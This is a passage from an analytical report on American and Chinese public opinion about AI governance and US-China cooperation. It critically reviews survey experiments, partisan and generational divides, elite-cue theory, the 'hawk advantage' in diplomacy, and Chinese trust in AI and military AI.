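or about 6 percentage points, and uneven weights would make it larger. Observed differences smaller than that are hard to tell from chance.

If a message truly changed support by 6 points, researchers would measure a smaller difference in about half of experiments like this one and report no effect. An effect has to be about 9 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 3-point effect that reliably would take roughly 4,400 people in each group.

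Zhang and Dafoe write that two of the messages failed to affect policy preferences, which is more safely read as meaning that neither had a large effect. Agreement with cooperation was about 3 points higher after the common-humanity message than in the control group. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 4 points to a gain of about 9, and a gain that large would matter in a close vote.

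The risk-of-war effect appears in the average score but not in the share who agree, because the score is somewhat more sensitive. The score also changes when people move from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" or from neutral to opposed.

Effects of a few points are small compared with the differences between the trade-off polls, where support for caution ranged from 35% to 80%. Unless Americans have become much easier to sway since 2018, a paragraph of rhetoric is unlikely to explain most of that range. Differences in the options the polls offered are a better explanation.

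### Arming and cooperating at the same time

Apart from any effect of the messages, the experiment found that people's views on military investment and on cooperation were almost unrelated, which may be its most useful result. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, on a scale where −1 would mean that everyone who favored one policy opposed the other to the same degree, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Views on military investment therefore explained only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in views on cooperation.

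There was therefore no particular reason in 2018 to expect Americans who supported more military AI to oppose a deal with China. In RAND's more recent survey, Sargent and colleagues similarly found that people who worried more about Chinese leadership were not clearly less likely to choose a multinational body to manage AI.

However, the true relationship may be more negative than −0.05, because agreement bias would have led some people to agree with both statements, which pushes the correlation upward. Asking each respondent to choose between the policies would have shown which one they would give up.

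Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29% of those who agreed with cooperation agreed with more military investment. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation, which suggests that the two views were almost unrelated. If they were, the figure should have been close to the share of the whole sample who agreed with investment, which was about 48%. The correlation is the better guide, because the 29% may count only one answer category, such as people who "somewhat" agreed with both statements.

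The risk-of-war group had the strongest negative correlation, −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people in this group were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. But with 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two correlations is about 0.12, twice the difference between these two groups.

### Where did Americans expect cooperation to work?

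The survey also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The highest average was 48%, for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. In the published answers, the averages were about 45% for preventing AI cyberattacks, 43% for banning lethal autonomous weapons, and 40% for both protecting the living standards of people who lose their jobs to automation and preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

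The low figure for surveillance makes sense, since the two governments disagree about civil liberties. The figure for safe AI is probably high partly because the wording is vague. Two governments would probably find it much easier to endorse "human values" than to give up a weapon. All five averages are below 50%, but they are forecasts and do not measure support.

### Asking the same people twice

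In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for limits on AI fell after respondents were reminded about China, but the poll's design is weaker because it had no control group. The firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024, according to the project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024).

The poll asked voters twice how quickly AI should be developed. In between, they read that slower development in the US might let China and its ruling party take the lead in AI, and were asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. In response, 43% chose China taking the lead, 36% chose rapid development in the US, and 22% did not know. Support for developing AI "as quickly as possible" rose from 19% the first time to 33% the second.

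This 14-point rise is far larger than anything in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, where a message about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect. The different design probably explains some of the gap, since the repeated question began with the word "now," which hinted that the pollster was looking for a change of mind. The 2018 message also only praised investment, while in 2024 the pollster told people that slowing down could make the country lose its lead, which gave them a new reason to reject limits. Some people may have changed their answers because of that risk, in which case part of the shift reflects real public opinion. To separate these explanations, the pollster could have asked half of the sample about China first and the other half about limits first, and then compared the two halves' first answers about limits.

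According to the group's summary, 14% of Americans changed their opinion. This is a net change, so more people may have switched, some in the opposite direction. The poll also shows that people who fear China do not necessarily want faster development. Since 43% of voters called Chinese leadership the greater risk and only 33% wanted the fastest development, at least 10% held the first view without the second.

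The 74% who did not trust the Communist Party to comply with an AI agreement chose "no trust" when the only other options were "somewhat trust" and "a great deal of trust." There was no option for people with a little trust, and many of them may have chosen "no trust." America's New Majority Project reports that 16% of Generation Z voters had a great deal of trust in the party, four times the share among all voters. That may reflect a generational difference, but careless answers from volunteers could produce the same result.

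People in both countries distrust the other side. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* reports parallel surveys in which each public trusted its own government most, and the rival government least, to govern AI. People who supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of institutions more, including the rival's. The surveys included no experiment, so it is unclear whether trust leads people to support cooperation or the reverse.

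### What happens when people hear both sides?

Most of these messages were one-sided, but a real agreement would face a public argument, with some politicians warning of war and others of surrender to China. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effects of competing messages in experiments on other subjects. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they found that competition changes the influence of messages but doesn't remove it, and that the strength of an argument matters more than how often people hear it. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they found that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

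If this holds for AI, experiments that measure opinion a few minutes after people read a single paragraph probably overstate the effect that paragraph would have in a balanced debate. A week of alarming news about China could also reduce support for an agreement announced during a calm month, even if the public had already heard every argument. Nobody seems to have tested how long the effects of messages about cooperation with China on AI last.

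A University of Maryland survey comes closest to a two-sided debate. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. Experts from both sides had checked the material. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that a ban would give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. 74% to 81% found the supporting arguments convincing, including the danger of the weapons getting out of control.

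In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty. At least 60% found each argument against it convincing, so at least 34% found an opposing argument convincing but favored the treaty anyway (60 + 74 − 100). Many people evidently accepted that a ban could help an enemy but thought the weapons were the greater danger. The treaty would also require more cooperation than talks, because it would put a United Nations agency in charge of monitoring and enforcement (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025).

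The Maryland survey can't show how the arguments affected support for the treaty, though, because everyone read both sides and there was no comparison group that hadn't. People can also call an argument convincing without changing their minds, and some respondents probably called every argument convincing. In addition, the proposal did not single out China.

Support was 7 points higher in 2024, at 81%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the later one sampled all adults, so the real decline may be smaller.

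### Experiments that change the agreement itself

Some more recent experiments vary the terms of a proposal and keep its description neutral. They use a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between two proposals with randomly combined features. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chance of being chosen.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 respondents in seven countries, 2,012 of them American. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation. International rules also had an advantage over national ones, but it was only about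 a quarter as large.

Americans shared the preference for safety but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, giving about 18,000 American choices. That is enough to detect a preference of about 3 points, so any American preference was probably smaller than that. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The two leading AI powers were therefore the only countries of the seven where respondents did not favor international rules.

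Respondents also read a balanced account of benefits and risks before each set of choices. Before judging rules for AI in warfare, for example, they read about its battlefield advantages and its dangers. Americans preferred safety even though they had just read a case for the technology. Across the full sample, the preference for international rules was strongest in warfare, where one might have expected talk of a race to weaken it most.

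None of this directly measures support for an agreement with China. The "international level" could mean rules with Canada and Japan, and an American who is indifferent between national and international rules in general might feel differently about rules negotiated with China. The researchers also did not tell a randomly chosen group of respondents that the countries were in a race.

An earlier conjoint experiment did name China in its proposals. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, between June and August 2024. They varied who had written an international AI proposal (the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together), how many countries had joined, what it covered and who would enforce it. Respondents in all six countries preferred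 United Nations leadership. They also liked broad participation and favored some forms of enforcement.

This suggests that the same terms may be more popular with a neutral sponsor than with a rival's name on them. It is also some indirect evidence that checks on compliance would increase support, although "enforcement" is much vaguer than foreign inspectors in an American data center. The smallest agreement in the experiment had 40 members, so the results can't be carried over to a deal between two governments. If people like broad participation because it leaves fewer countries free to cheat, they might find a two-country limit less attractive than the polls on pauses suggest.

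### Does it matter what the other side does?

Reciprocity, the willingness to treat another country as it treats one's own, could matter more to an AI agreement than any slogan, since many objections to slowing down assume that China won't slow down. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men feared nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Message testing can't show how common this view is among Americans, but it shows that people can oppose a slowdown by one country and still favor a mutual limit.

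Most of the experimental evidence on reciprocity comes from trade and investment. *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* (Chilton, Milner and Tingley, 2017) tested in both the United States and China whether people judge foreign takeovers of domestic companies partly by how the buyer's country treats foreign investors. The subject is distant from AI safety, but a similar test would be easy to design for a limit on AI training. Some respondents would read that China had already accepted the limit, and others that China had refused.

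*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for trade, partly because people wanted to retaliate against the United States. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. American chip controls could therefore make Chinese citizens less willing to cooperate on AI, even if officials in Washington treat the controls and the safety talks as separate. However, the experiments did not ask about safety agreements, and people who want to retaliate over trade may still find a warning channel useful.

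Only one small pilot seems to have used random assignment to study answers about mutual inspections and a mutual pause. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of the website LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers urged a military strike because China was about to hand control of its systems to a rapidly improving AI. The average estimate for mutual inspections of laboratories and data centers was 28% in this group and 23% in the other. For a mutual pause, the figures were 19% and 13%. All four estimates were higher after the crisis scenario, and a combined test gave a 4% probability of such a result by chance.

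The pilot measured what people expected, though, not what they wanted. Someone who has just imagined a near-war may think that governments will be frightened into a deal without liking the idea any better. With about 21 people in each group, two or three unusual forecasts could also have produced much of the difference. Readers of a site known for its discussions of AI risk are also a poor guide to the American public. A larger experiment would need to ask a representative sample whether they support inspections or a pause, and ask again weeks later, after the memory of the crisis scenario had begun to fade.

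## Which Americans favor cooperation, and do they follow their leaders?

On cooperation with China, Republicans outside Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement are closer to Democrats than to MAGA Republicans. In a July 2026 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Kafura found that 57% of non-MAGA Republicans favored friendly cooperation and engagement, as did 64% of moderate and conservative Democrats and 72% of liberal Democrats. Among MAGA Republicans, 63% preferred to limit the growth of China's power, so at most 37% could have favored cooperation. According to the Council, MAGA Republicans also consider tariffs on Chinese goods a success, while other Republicans do not.

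MAGA supporters made up 61% of the Republicans in the July survey, so at most about 45% of Republicans overall supported cooperation (0.61 × 37 + 0.39 × 57).

Democrats and Republicans also want different things from the relationship with China. In the Brookings and Chicago Council survey last fall, a majority of Democrats called cooperation on shared challenges such as climate change and arms control a very important goal, EconoTimes reports. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with parity. A limit that held both countries' AI at the same level would create that parity, while a warning channel would not.

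### Where the parties differ most

The gap between the parties on AI varies widely by question. The table combines results from Pew Research Center on leading in AI (June 2026), Vigers and Lall on allies and safety rules (2025), and CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, on autonomous weapons (2025). All figures are percentages.

| Position | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
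| It is extremely or very important for the US to lead in AI | 54 | 34 | 20 |
| The US should develop AI with a broad group of allies | 30 | 58 | 28 |
| Keep AI safety rules even if development is slower | 79 | 88 | 9 |
| Work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75 | 77 | 2 |

Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree more about America's position in the world than about safety. The two Gallup results are the best evidence because they come from the same survey, where the gap between the parties was 28 points on allies and 9 on safety rules. But the 28-point gap overstates their disagreement about whether to work with other countries at all, because some Republicans preferred a smaller group of close allies and only 19% wanted the United States to develop AI alone.

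The tiny gap between the parties on autonomous weapons may partly reflect the briefing and the arguments on both sides that respondents read first. The parties might also divide over a treaty that named China.

Republicans are again divided when the question names China. Politico's *Poll*, an article about Trump voters' views of AI published before the 2026 midterms, reports that 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed faster. MAGA Trump voters, the group most loyal to Trump, split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for beating China. Change Research found that more Republicans favored stricter AI rules than opposed them when the rules might give China the lead, though Republicans were more opposed than other voters.

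One recent poll did cover an AI agreement with China, but only among Republican voters. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned the survey of 750 voters, conducted May 8 to 10, days before Trump flew to Beijing. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported Trump negotiating the agreement, 9% opposed it and 14% were not sure.

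The agreement in the question was one-sided, with no mention of anything the United States would give up. Trump would "force them to agree to American rules," which would stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. A Republican could support this as a way to limit China's power. The 77% therefore suggests that most Republican voters don't object to Trump negotiating with China about AI, but it is very weak evidence of support for a deal that would also bind American companies.

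### Age, gender and education

Pew's respondents differed even more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 51% of those aged 50 to 64, 37% of those aged 30 to 49, and 26% of those under 30.

Young adults lean Democratic, but this can't explain the whole 30-point difference between people under 30 and people over 65. The gap between the parties was only 20 points. If age made no difference within either party, the two age groups would differ by at most 20 points, even if everyone under 30 were a Democrat and everyone over 65 a Republican.

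Men were more likely than women to consider leading that important (50% to 36%), and people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to than those without one (50% to 39%). In the December 2025 Fox News poll, majorities of every group favored careful development, but support was higher among women and voters under 30 than among men and voters over 65. None of these results measures support for working with China, and people who don't care who leads in AI may have no opinion about a treaty either.

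*Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026) provides more direct evidence on age. This Chicago Council report draws mainly on the council's July 2025 survey. The table shows responses to two of the questions, in percent.

| Generation (birth years) | Favor engagement, 2024 | Favor engagement, 2025 | China's rise a critical threat, 2020 | China's rise a critical threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
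| Generation Z (1997–2013) | 38 | 59 | 50 | 34 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 42 | 58 | 33 | 43 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 40 | 48 | 36 | 56 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 38 | 48 | 42 | 62 |

Young Americans are also less likely to want to stop American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Generation Z was almost evenly divided, with 49% in favor of stopping these sales and 46% against, while 80% of Boomers were in favor. In the American Compass poll, 68% of Generation Z wanted to encourage Chinese investment in the United States, while most Americans did not.

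### Will young Americans change their minds as they age?

Such a gap could arise in two ways. If it reflects life stage, people worry more about rival powers as they grow older, and today's 25-year-olds will eventually think like today's 65-year-olds. If it reflects a lasting difference between generations, today's young adults will keep their views, and the country will become friendlier to China as older people die. A single survey can't distinguish the two explanations, because everyone born in 2000 is also the same age. Repeated surveys can help, though events that affect everyone complicate the comparison.

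There is some evidence that the difference between generations persists as people age. A 2018 report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs cites a 2012 Council finding that Millennials were much less alarmed than older Americans about China's rise. In 2025, when the youngest Millennials were nearly 30 and the oldest were in their 40s, they were still less worried than Generation X or the Boomers.

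But neither life stage nor generation easily explains Jin and Kafura's figures on engagement. Generation Z and the Boomers were equally supportive in 2024, at 38%, and the gap between them opened within a year, too short a time for aging or population turnover to have much effect. Something that happened between the two surveys must have affected young people more. Possible explanations include Trump's tariffs, which younger Americans oppose more strongly, and young people's ties to the Democratic Party. Because the gap opened so quickly, it could also close quickly.

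The figures on threat also need care. Jin and Kafura say Generation Z has remained the least worried generation, but in their data it was the most worried in 2020, at 50%. Its adult members were then only 18 to 23, so the survey probably included few of them and the 50% may be a fluke. The group surveyed has also changed since then, because people who were 13 in 2020 were old enough to take part by 2025.

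Young adults view China more favorably than older adults do in many other countries too. In Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026), 70% of Mexicans aged 18 to 34 had a favorable view, compared with 44% of those aged 50 and over. In South Africa, the figures were 59% and 40%. American party politics therefore can't be the only cause of the age gap, but the pattern could reflect either people's stage of life or a worldwide generational change.

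Even if the generational gap lasts, it will change national opinion slowly. In 2025, Generation Z was 11 points more supportive of engagement than Boomers. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, or roughly 1.5% of adults. If they replaced older people who were 11 points less supportive, national support would rise by less than 2 points in a decade (0.15 × 11 ≈ 1.7). Support rose by 17 points between 2024 and 2026, so most of the recent change must have come from people changing their minds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found significant party differences within Generation Z on Taiwan and other foreign policy issues.

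### How elite cues work

When many people change their minds at once, they may be responding to elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures that people use to form opinions. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, presents an influential theory of how such cues spread. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, the theory starts from the fact that people differ greatly in how much political information reaches them, and holds that they can judge it critically only if they know something about politics. It also assumes that people seldom have fixed attitudes on specific issues, and that they answer pollsters using whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds at the time.

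A message therefore has to reach someone and then be accepted, and the chance that it changes an opinion is the product of the two probabilities. Take some made-up numbers for a Democratic senator who praises AI talks with Beijing in the hope of persuading Republicans:

| How closely Republicans follow politics | Message reaches them | Accept it if it reaches them | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
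| Hardly at all | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Moderately | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Very closely | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Republicans who hardly follow politics mostly miss a Democratic senator's message, while those who follow politics closely recognize it as a Democrat's argument and reject it. The senator is most persuasive to Republicans who follow politics moderately. If Trump gave the same speech, the Republicans who follow politics most closely would recognize a leader they trust, and many more of them would presumably accept the argument.

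Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, used repeated interviews with the same people to see whether they chose a politician or a policy first. In a YouGov article about his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, he explains that voters' earlier policy views rarely changed their vote or even their approval of a candidate. They usually picked a candidate for some other reason, such as the economy, and then adopted that candidate's positions.

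Lenz also gives an example from a single survey. Among people who knew where the candidates and parties stood on abortion, 74% of those who thought it should always be legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. Lenz argues that opinions on two unrelated issues can be this closely linked only if people follow their leaders. That seems too strong. Religion or upbringing could shape both opinions, so his repeated interviews are better evidence.

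To separate loyalty from ideology, Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real statements in which Trump had taken both conservative and liberal positions. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was conservative or liberal. Republicans who were following their principles should have accepted only the conservative positions.

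That last result is compatible with Zaller's theory, in which people who ignore politics are hard to reach, because the experiment showed Trump's position to every respondent. It measured only whether they accepted the cue. Outside a survey, many of them would never have heard it. The same applies to cues about an AI warning channel, which got far less attention than Trump's tariffs.

Field experiments avoid some of this artificiality. EGAP, a research network, describes two in which American legislators sent constituents letters about their policy positions. Voters who had opposed a policy became significantly more likely to support it after receiving a letter in its favor. Opinions on AI diplomacy should be at least as easy to influence, given how many people tell pollsters they are not sure.

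### Did Republicans follow Trump toward Beijing?

Trump's second term offers a rough test of whether Americans follow their leaders on China. After a trade war in 2025, he softened his language about China, sought a personal relationship with Xi and visited Beijing. His supporters had reason to follow him: 71% of Republicans were confident that he could make good decisions about China, according to ThePrint's report on a Pew study published before the May visit. If leaders were the main influence on public opinion, Republicans should have warmed to China the most, especially those in the MAGA movement.

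Kafura concludes that Trump's base has not embraced his shift toward engagement with China. In the Pew Research Center (2026) survey from March, the share of Democrats with a favorable view of China had risen from 26% to 34% in a year, while the share of Republicans had barely changed, from 16% to 18%. In July, two months after the Beijing visit, most MAGA Republicans still wanted to limit China's power.

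However, the 63% who wanted to limit China is a figure from one point in time, so it doesn't show whether Trump's supporters changed their views. If the figure had been 75% before his visit, many of them would have followed him. The closest available measure of change covers all Republicans. Their average rating of China rose from 20 to 31 between August 2024 and July 2026, and the Chicago Council reports that a growing number of them favor cooperation. This shift is in the direction of Trump's cue, but the average rating among Democrats, who generally dislike him, rose further, from 29 to 45.

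The theory also has trouble explaining why Democrats warmed. Only 11% of them trusted Trump on China, so they were hardly following him. In 2025 they may have been reacting against him, since opposing Trump then meant opposing a trade war with China. If that were their main motive, they should have cooled once he began praising Xi, but in July 2026 about two-thirds still favored cooperation.

Trump's mixed signals could explain much of the Republican reluctance. While courting Xi, he also said that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, publicly rejected guardrails and tightened controls on chips. A loyal supporter could reasonably conclude that he wants both friendly summits and a decisive American lead. If so, MAGA Republicans are still following Trump on AI and don't think his position has changed.

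Attitudes toward AI companies fit that explanation. *The Washington Times (2026)* reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of them in 2024. Two years later, under an administration that champions AI, Republicans' views had improved and almost no Democrats viewed the companies favorably. Cue theory would predict both shifts, though job losses or the companies' own behavior may have contributed.

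On AI regulation, though, Trump has had much less success. Only 13% of Trump voters in the Politico poll wanted the federal government to stay out of it. ARI also asked Republican voters to choose between statements by two Trump advisers. The former White House AI czar David Sacks had said, "We've got to let the private sector cook," and Treasury Secretary Bessent had promised to "make sure that things stay safe." Voters preferred Bessent's statement by 71% to 12%. ARI picked the quotations, and the slang probably hurt Sacks, but the size of the gap suggests that Republicans don't automatically adopt a deregulatory position because it comes from the White House.

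Older opinions may also be harder to shift than new ones. In his first term, Trump himself presented China as a competitor that had damaged American manufacturing, and his supporters heard that message for years. Zaller accepts in a later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that his book understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Distrust of China could be one such opinion, even if leaders can easily shape views on a particular AI agreement.

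A survey experiment would be a much better test. Researchers could describe the same limit on AI training to all respondents and tell a randomly chosen half that Trump supports it. If MAGA Republicans in that half were much more favorable than those in the other half, MAGA Republicans' current preference for limiting China would be a poor guide to how they would react to a deal Trump supported.

### Can a hawk sell a deal?

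Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 gave rise to the idea that hawks, leaders who favor confrontation, have an advantage in making peace. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) explains the usual reasoning that voters know less than their leaders about foreign affairs, so they look at who is proposing a policy. When a dove, a leader who prefers compromise, wants a deal with a rival, voters can't tell whether the deal is wise or the dove would have wanted one anyway. A hawk who dislikes deals has less reason to propose a bad one.

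Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2018) tested this in an experiment about China. In April and May 2017, 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027, when relations with China are very tense. A random half learned that Richards was a hawk and the rest that he was a dove, and the researchers also varied his party. Some respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and canceled military exercises there, and others that he had kept the existing policy.

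The peaceful gesture increased disapproval of the dove by 35 points but of the hawk by only 12, an advantage of 23 points. With about 300 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for that advantage is roughly

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.113,

or 11 points, ignoring any weights. So the advantage is very unlikely to be chance, but it could be anywhere from about 12 points to 34.

Mattes and Weeks next told respondents how China had reacted. When China exploited the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more than the hawk. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Their journal article, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), attributes the hawk's advantage to voters being more confident that conciliation was right when a hawk pursued it, and to their seeing such a hawk as a moderate.

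It is tempting to conclude that Trump could sell Americans an AI agreement that a Democrat could not. But a hawk's advantage is only relative, since before China responded the gesture made even the hawkish Richards less popular. Trump's reputation is also less clear than that of a fictional president. He spent years attacking China and then praised Xi, so voters may no longer see a deal with Beijing as out of character. (In 2018, when Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump might enjoy the advantage in talks with North Korea, three other scholars of the subject disagreed.)

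An AI agreement should be easier to accept than an Arctic withdrawal because it would bind China too, whereas Richards made a concession without getting anything in return. But support could be lower because limits on AI would affect American companies and perhaps the tools people use at work, and the agreement would need inspectors to show that China was complying. The experiment also measured approval of the president, and someone can disapprove of a president while supporting the agreement, or the reverse.

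Trump may have a second kind of credibility on AI because he has resisted restrictions on the technology itself. If he said a limit had become necessary, people who share his dislike of regulation might take the warning more seriously than one from a longtime campaigner for a pause. Nobody appears to have tested this. Goldfien also argues that the hawk's advantage depends on leaders having to answer to voters, so it would not apply to Xi, and a dove may be better placed to make peace in an autocracy.

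## What do Chinese citizens think about AI and about working with the United States?

Trust in AI, views of the United States, and support for working with the US on AI are separate attitudes, though discussions of Chinese opinion often treat them as one. A Chinese engineer might trust AI, distrust the US government, and still want the two governments to warn each other about AI accidents. Several international polls have measured trust in AI in China, and three research projects asked Chinese citizens about the United States in 2025, but the most direct evidence on US-China cooperation over AI is a 2024 survey of students at two universities in Beijing.

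### How much do Chinese citizens trust AI?

In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people online in each of five countries how much they trusted AI. In China 87% trusted it, compared with 32% in the United States, according to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). This is one of the few direct comparisons available, because Edelman asked the same question in both countries. Trust had risen by 9 points in China since November 2023, and by 2 points in the United States. Trust hardly varied with age in China, but in the United States 40% of people under 35 trusted AI, compared with 23% of those aged 55 and over.

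Chinese people clearly trust AI more than Americans do, but the 87% figure is uncertain. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) gives 72% for China and again 32% for the United States. The two Chinese figures differ by 15 points, and if both samples had about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4. Either Chinese trust in AI rose quickly, or the surveys differed in some way that affected only the Chinese answers.

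Chinese respondents also gave high ratings to almost everyone Edelman asked about. Of these respondents, 88% trusted their friends and family to tell the truth about generative AI, 87% trusted scientists or AI researchers, and 83% trusted chief executives. The American figures varied much more, at 71%, 53% and 27% respectively. More strangely, 85% of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of the Americans who trusted AI.

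People can trust a technology and still feel unable to avoid it, but agreement bias probably raised both Chinese figures. Edelman asked these questions on a nine-point scale and counted the top four answers, so a habit of choosing numbers just above the middle would be enough to produce very high percentages. On another question, with a five-point scale, 54% of Chinese respondents embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% of Americans. At least 33% of the Chinese sample therefore trusted AI without embracing it (87 − 54 = 33).

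*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has newer figures, which are also easier to interpret because respondents rated statements about AI's risks as well as its benefits. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026. The table shows average answers to some of the statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

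| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI will drive significant economic expansion in my country | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| AI will help governments plan and manage crises more efficiently | 5.39 | 4.45 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.89 | 5.59 |

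Chinese respondents scored lower on all of the risks, with the largest gap over losing control. A tendency to agree with any statement would have raised their scores on the risks too, so it can't explain why they appear more optimistic.

Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI but also concerned about its risks. Their average answer was above the scale's midpoint of 4 for every risk, though they seem less worried than Americans. Both publics rated the existential threat from unchecked development as the most credible of these risks.

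People who have high trust in AI and expect great benefits from it could be more willing to support joint research but less willing to accept limits on development. This is only a guess, because neither Edelman nor Ipsos asked about cooperation.

### Military AI

Respondents to the nine-country survey also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Chinese respondents were more accepting than Americans of all six, averaging 5.39 overall compared with 4.88. Using AI to analyze satellite images and find enemy supply routes scored 5.50 in China and 5.22 in the United States. Both groups gave their lowest rating to a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, which scored 4.98 in China and 4.31 in the United States.

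Jungherr and colleagues warn that people in different countries may use the scale differently, so the gap between the two averages is approximate. Comparisons within each country are more reliable. Citizens of both countries were most reluctant to support AI that attacks without a human making the decision. Support for it was 0.42 points lower in China and 0.52 points lower in the United States than support for AI that suggests attacks to human commanders.

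These survey answers are the closest thing to evidence on how the Chinese public would see the November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. Chinese respondents tended to agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (5.49), though less strongly than Americans (6.05). But most also seem to have found the automatic defense system fairly appropriate. Some may have assumed it would shoot down drones and missiles rather than kill people, and others may not have noticed that their answers conflicted.

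Other answers also conflict. Chinese respondents agreed more than Americans that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests (5.54 to 5.04), but also that military force is never justified (4.00 to 3.70). A more hawkish public should have scored lower on the second statement. Agreement bias could explain part of the difference on military force, though it may not explain Chinese optimism about AI.

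Across the nine countries, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, after allowing for other attitudes. Each extra point on the risk scale went with about 0.1 points more support, fairly consistently from country to country. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may think their own military needs it if rivals have it. A less worrying explanation they offer is that a high risk score partly reflects a belief that AI is important. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but campaigners for an agreement can't assume that alarm about AI will create support for one.

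### Views of the United States

Jungherr and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the major powers to behave responsibly in the world. Chinese and American respondents distrusted each other's countries about equally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average Chinese rating of the United States was 3.22 and the average American rating of China was 2.90. Each public rated its own country much higher, at 6.17 in China and 4.64 in the United States.

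From April 25 to June 16, 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, a nonprofit founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, surveyed 1,002 adults in mainland China by calling random mobile phone numbers. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 17% considered the United States a friend of China. No country in the survey had a lower share, though Japan was close at 18%.

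However, only 15% of respondents wanted China mainly to limit American power, while 23% wanted it mainly to pursue friendly cooperation. Another 61% preferred a mixture, with cooperation or limits "when appropriate." That option would be hard to object to, since it leaves open when either would be appropriate. The Council's question for Americans has no middle option, so the 23% can't be compared with the 57% of Americans who favored friendly cooperation in July 2026.

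The interviews happened to straddle May 12, when the two governments announced a truce in their trade war. Before the announcement, 18% of respondents favored friendly cooperation, and afterward 28% did. The share who saw the United States as a friend rose from 13% to 20%. If about half of the interviews took place on each side of the date, the margin of error for the change in support for cooperation, using the survey's design effect of 1.77, is

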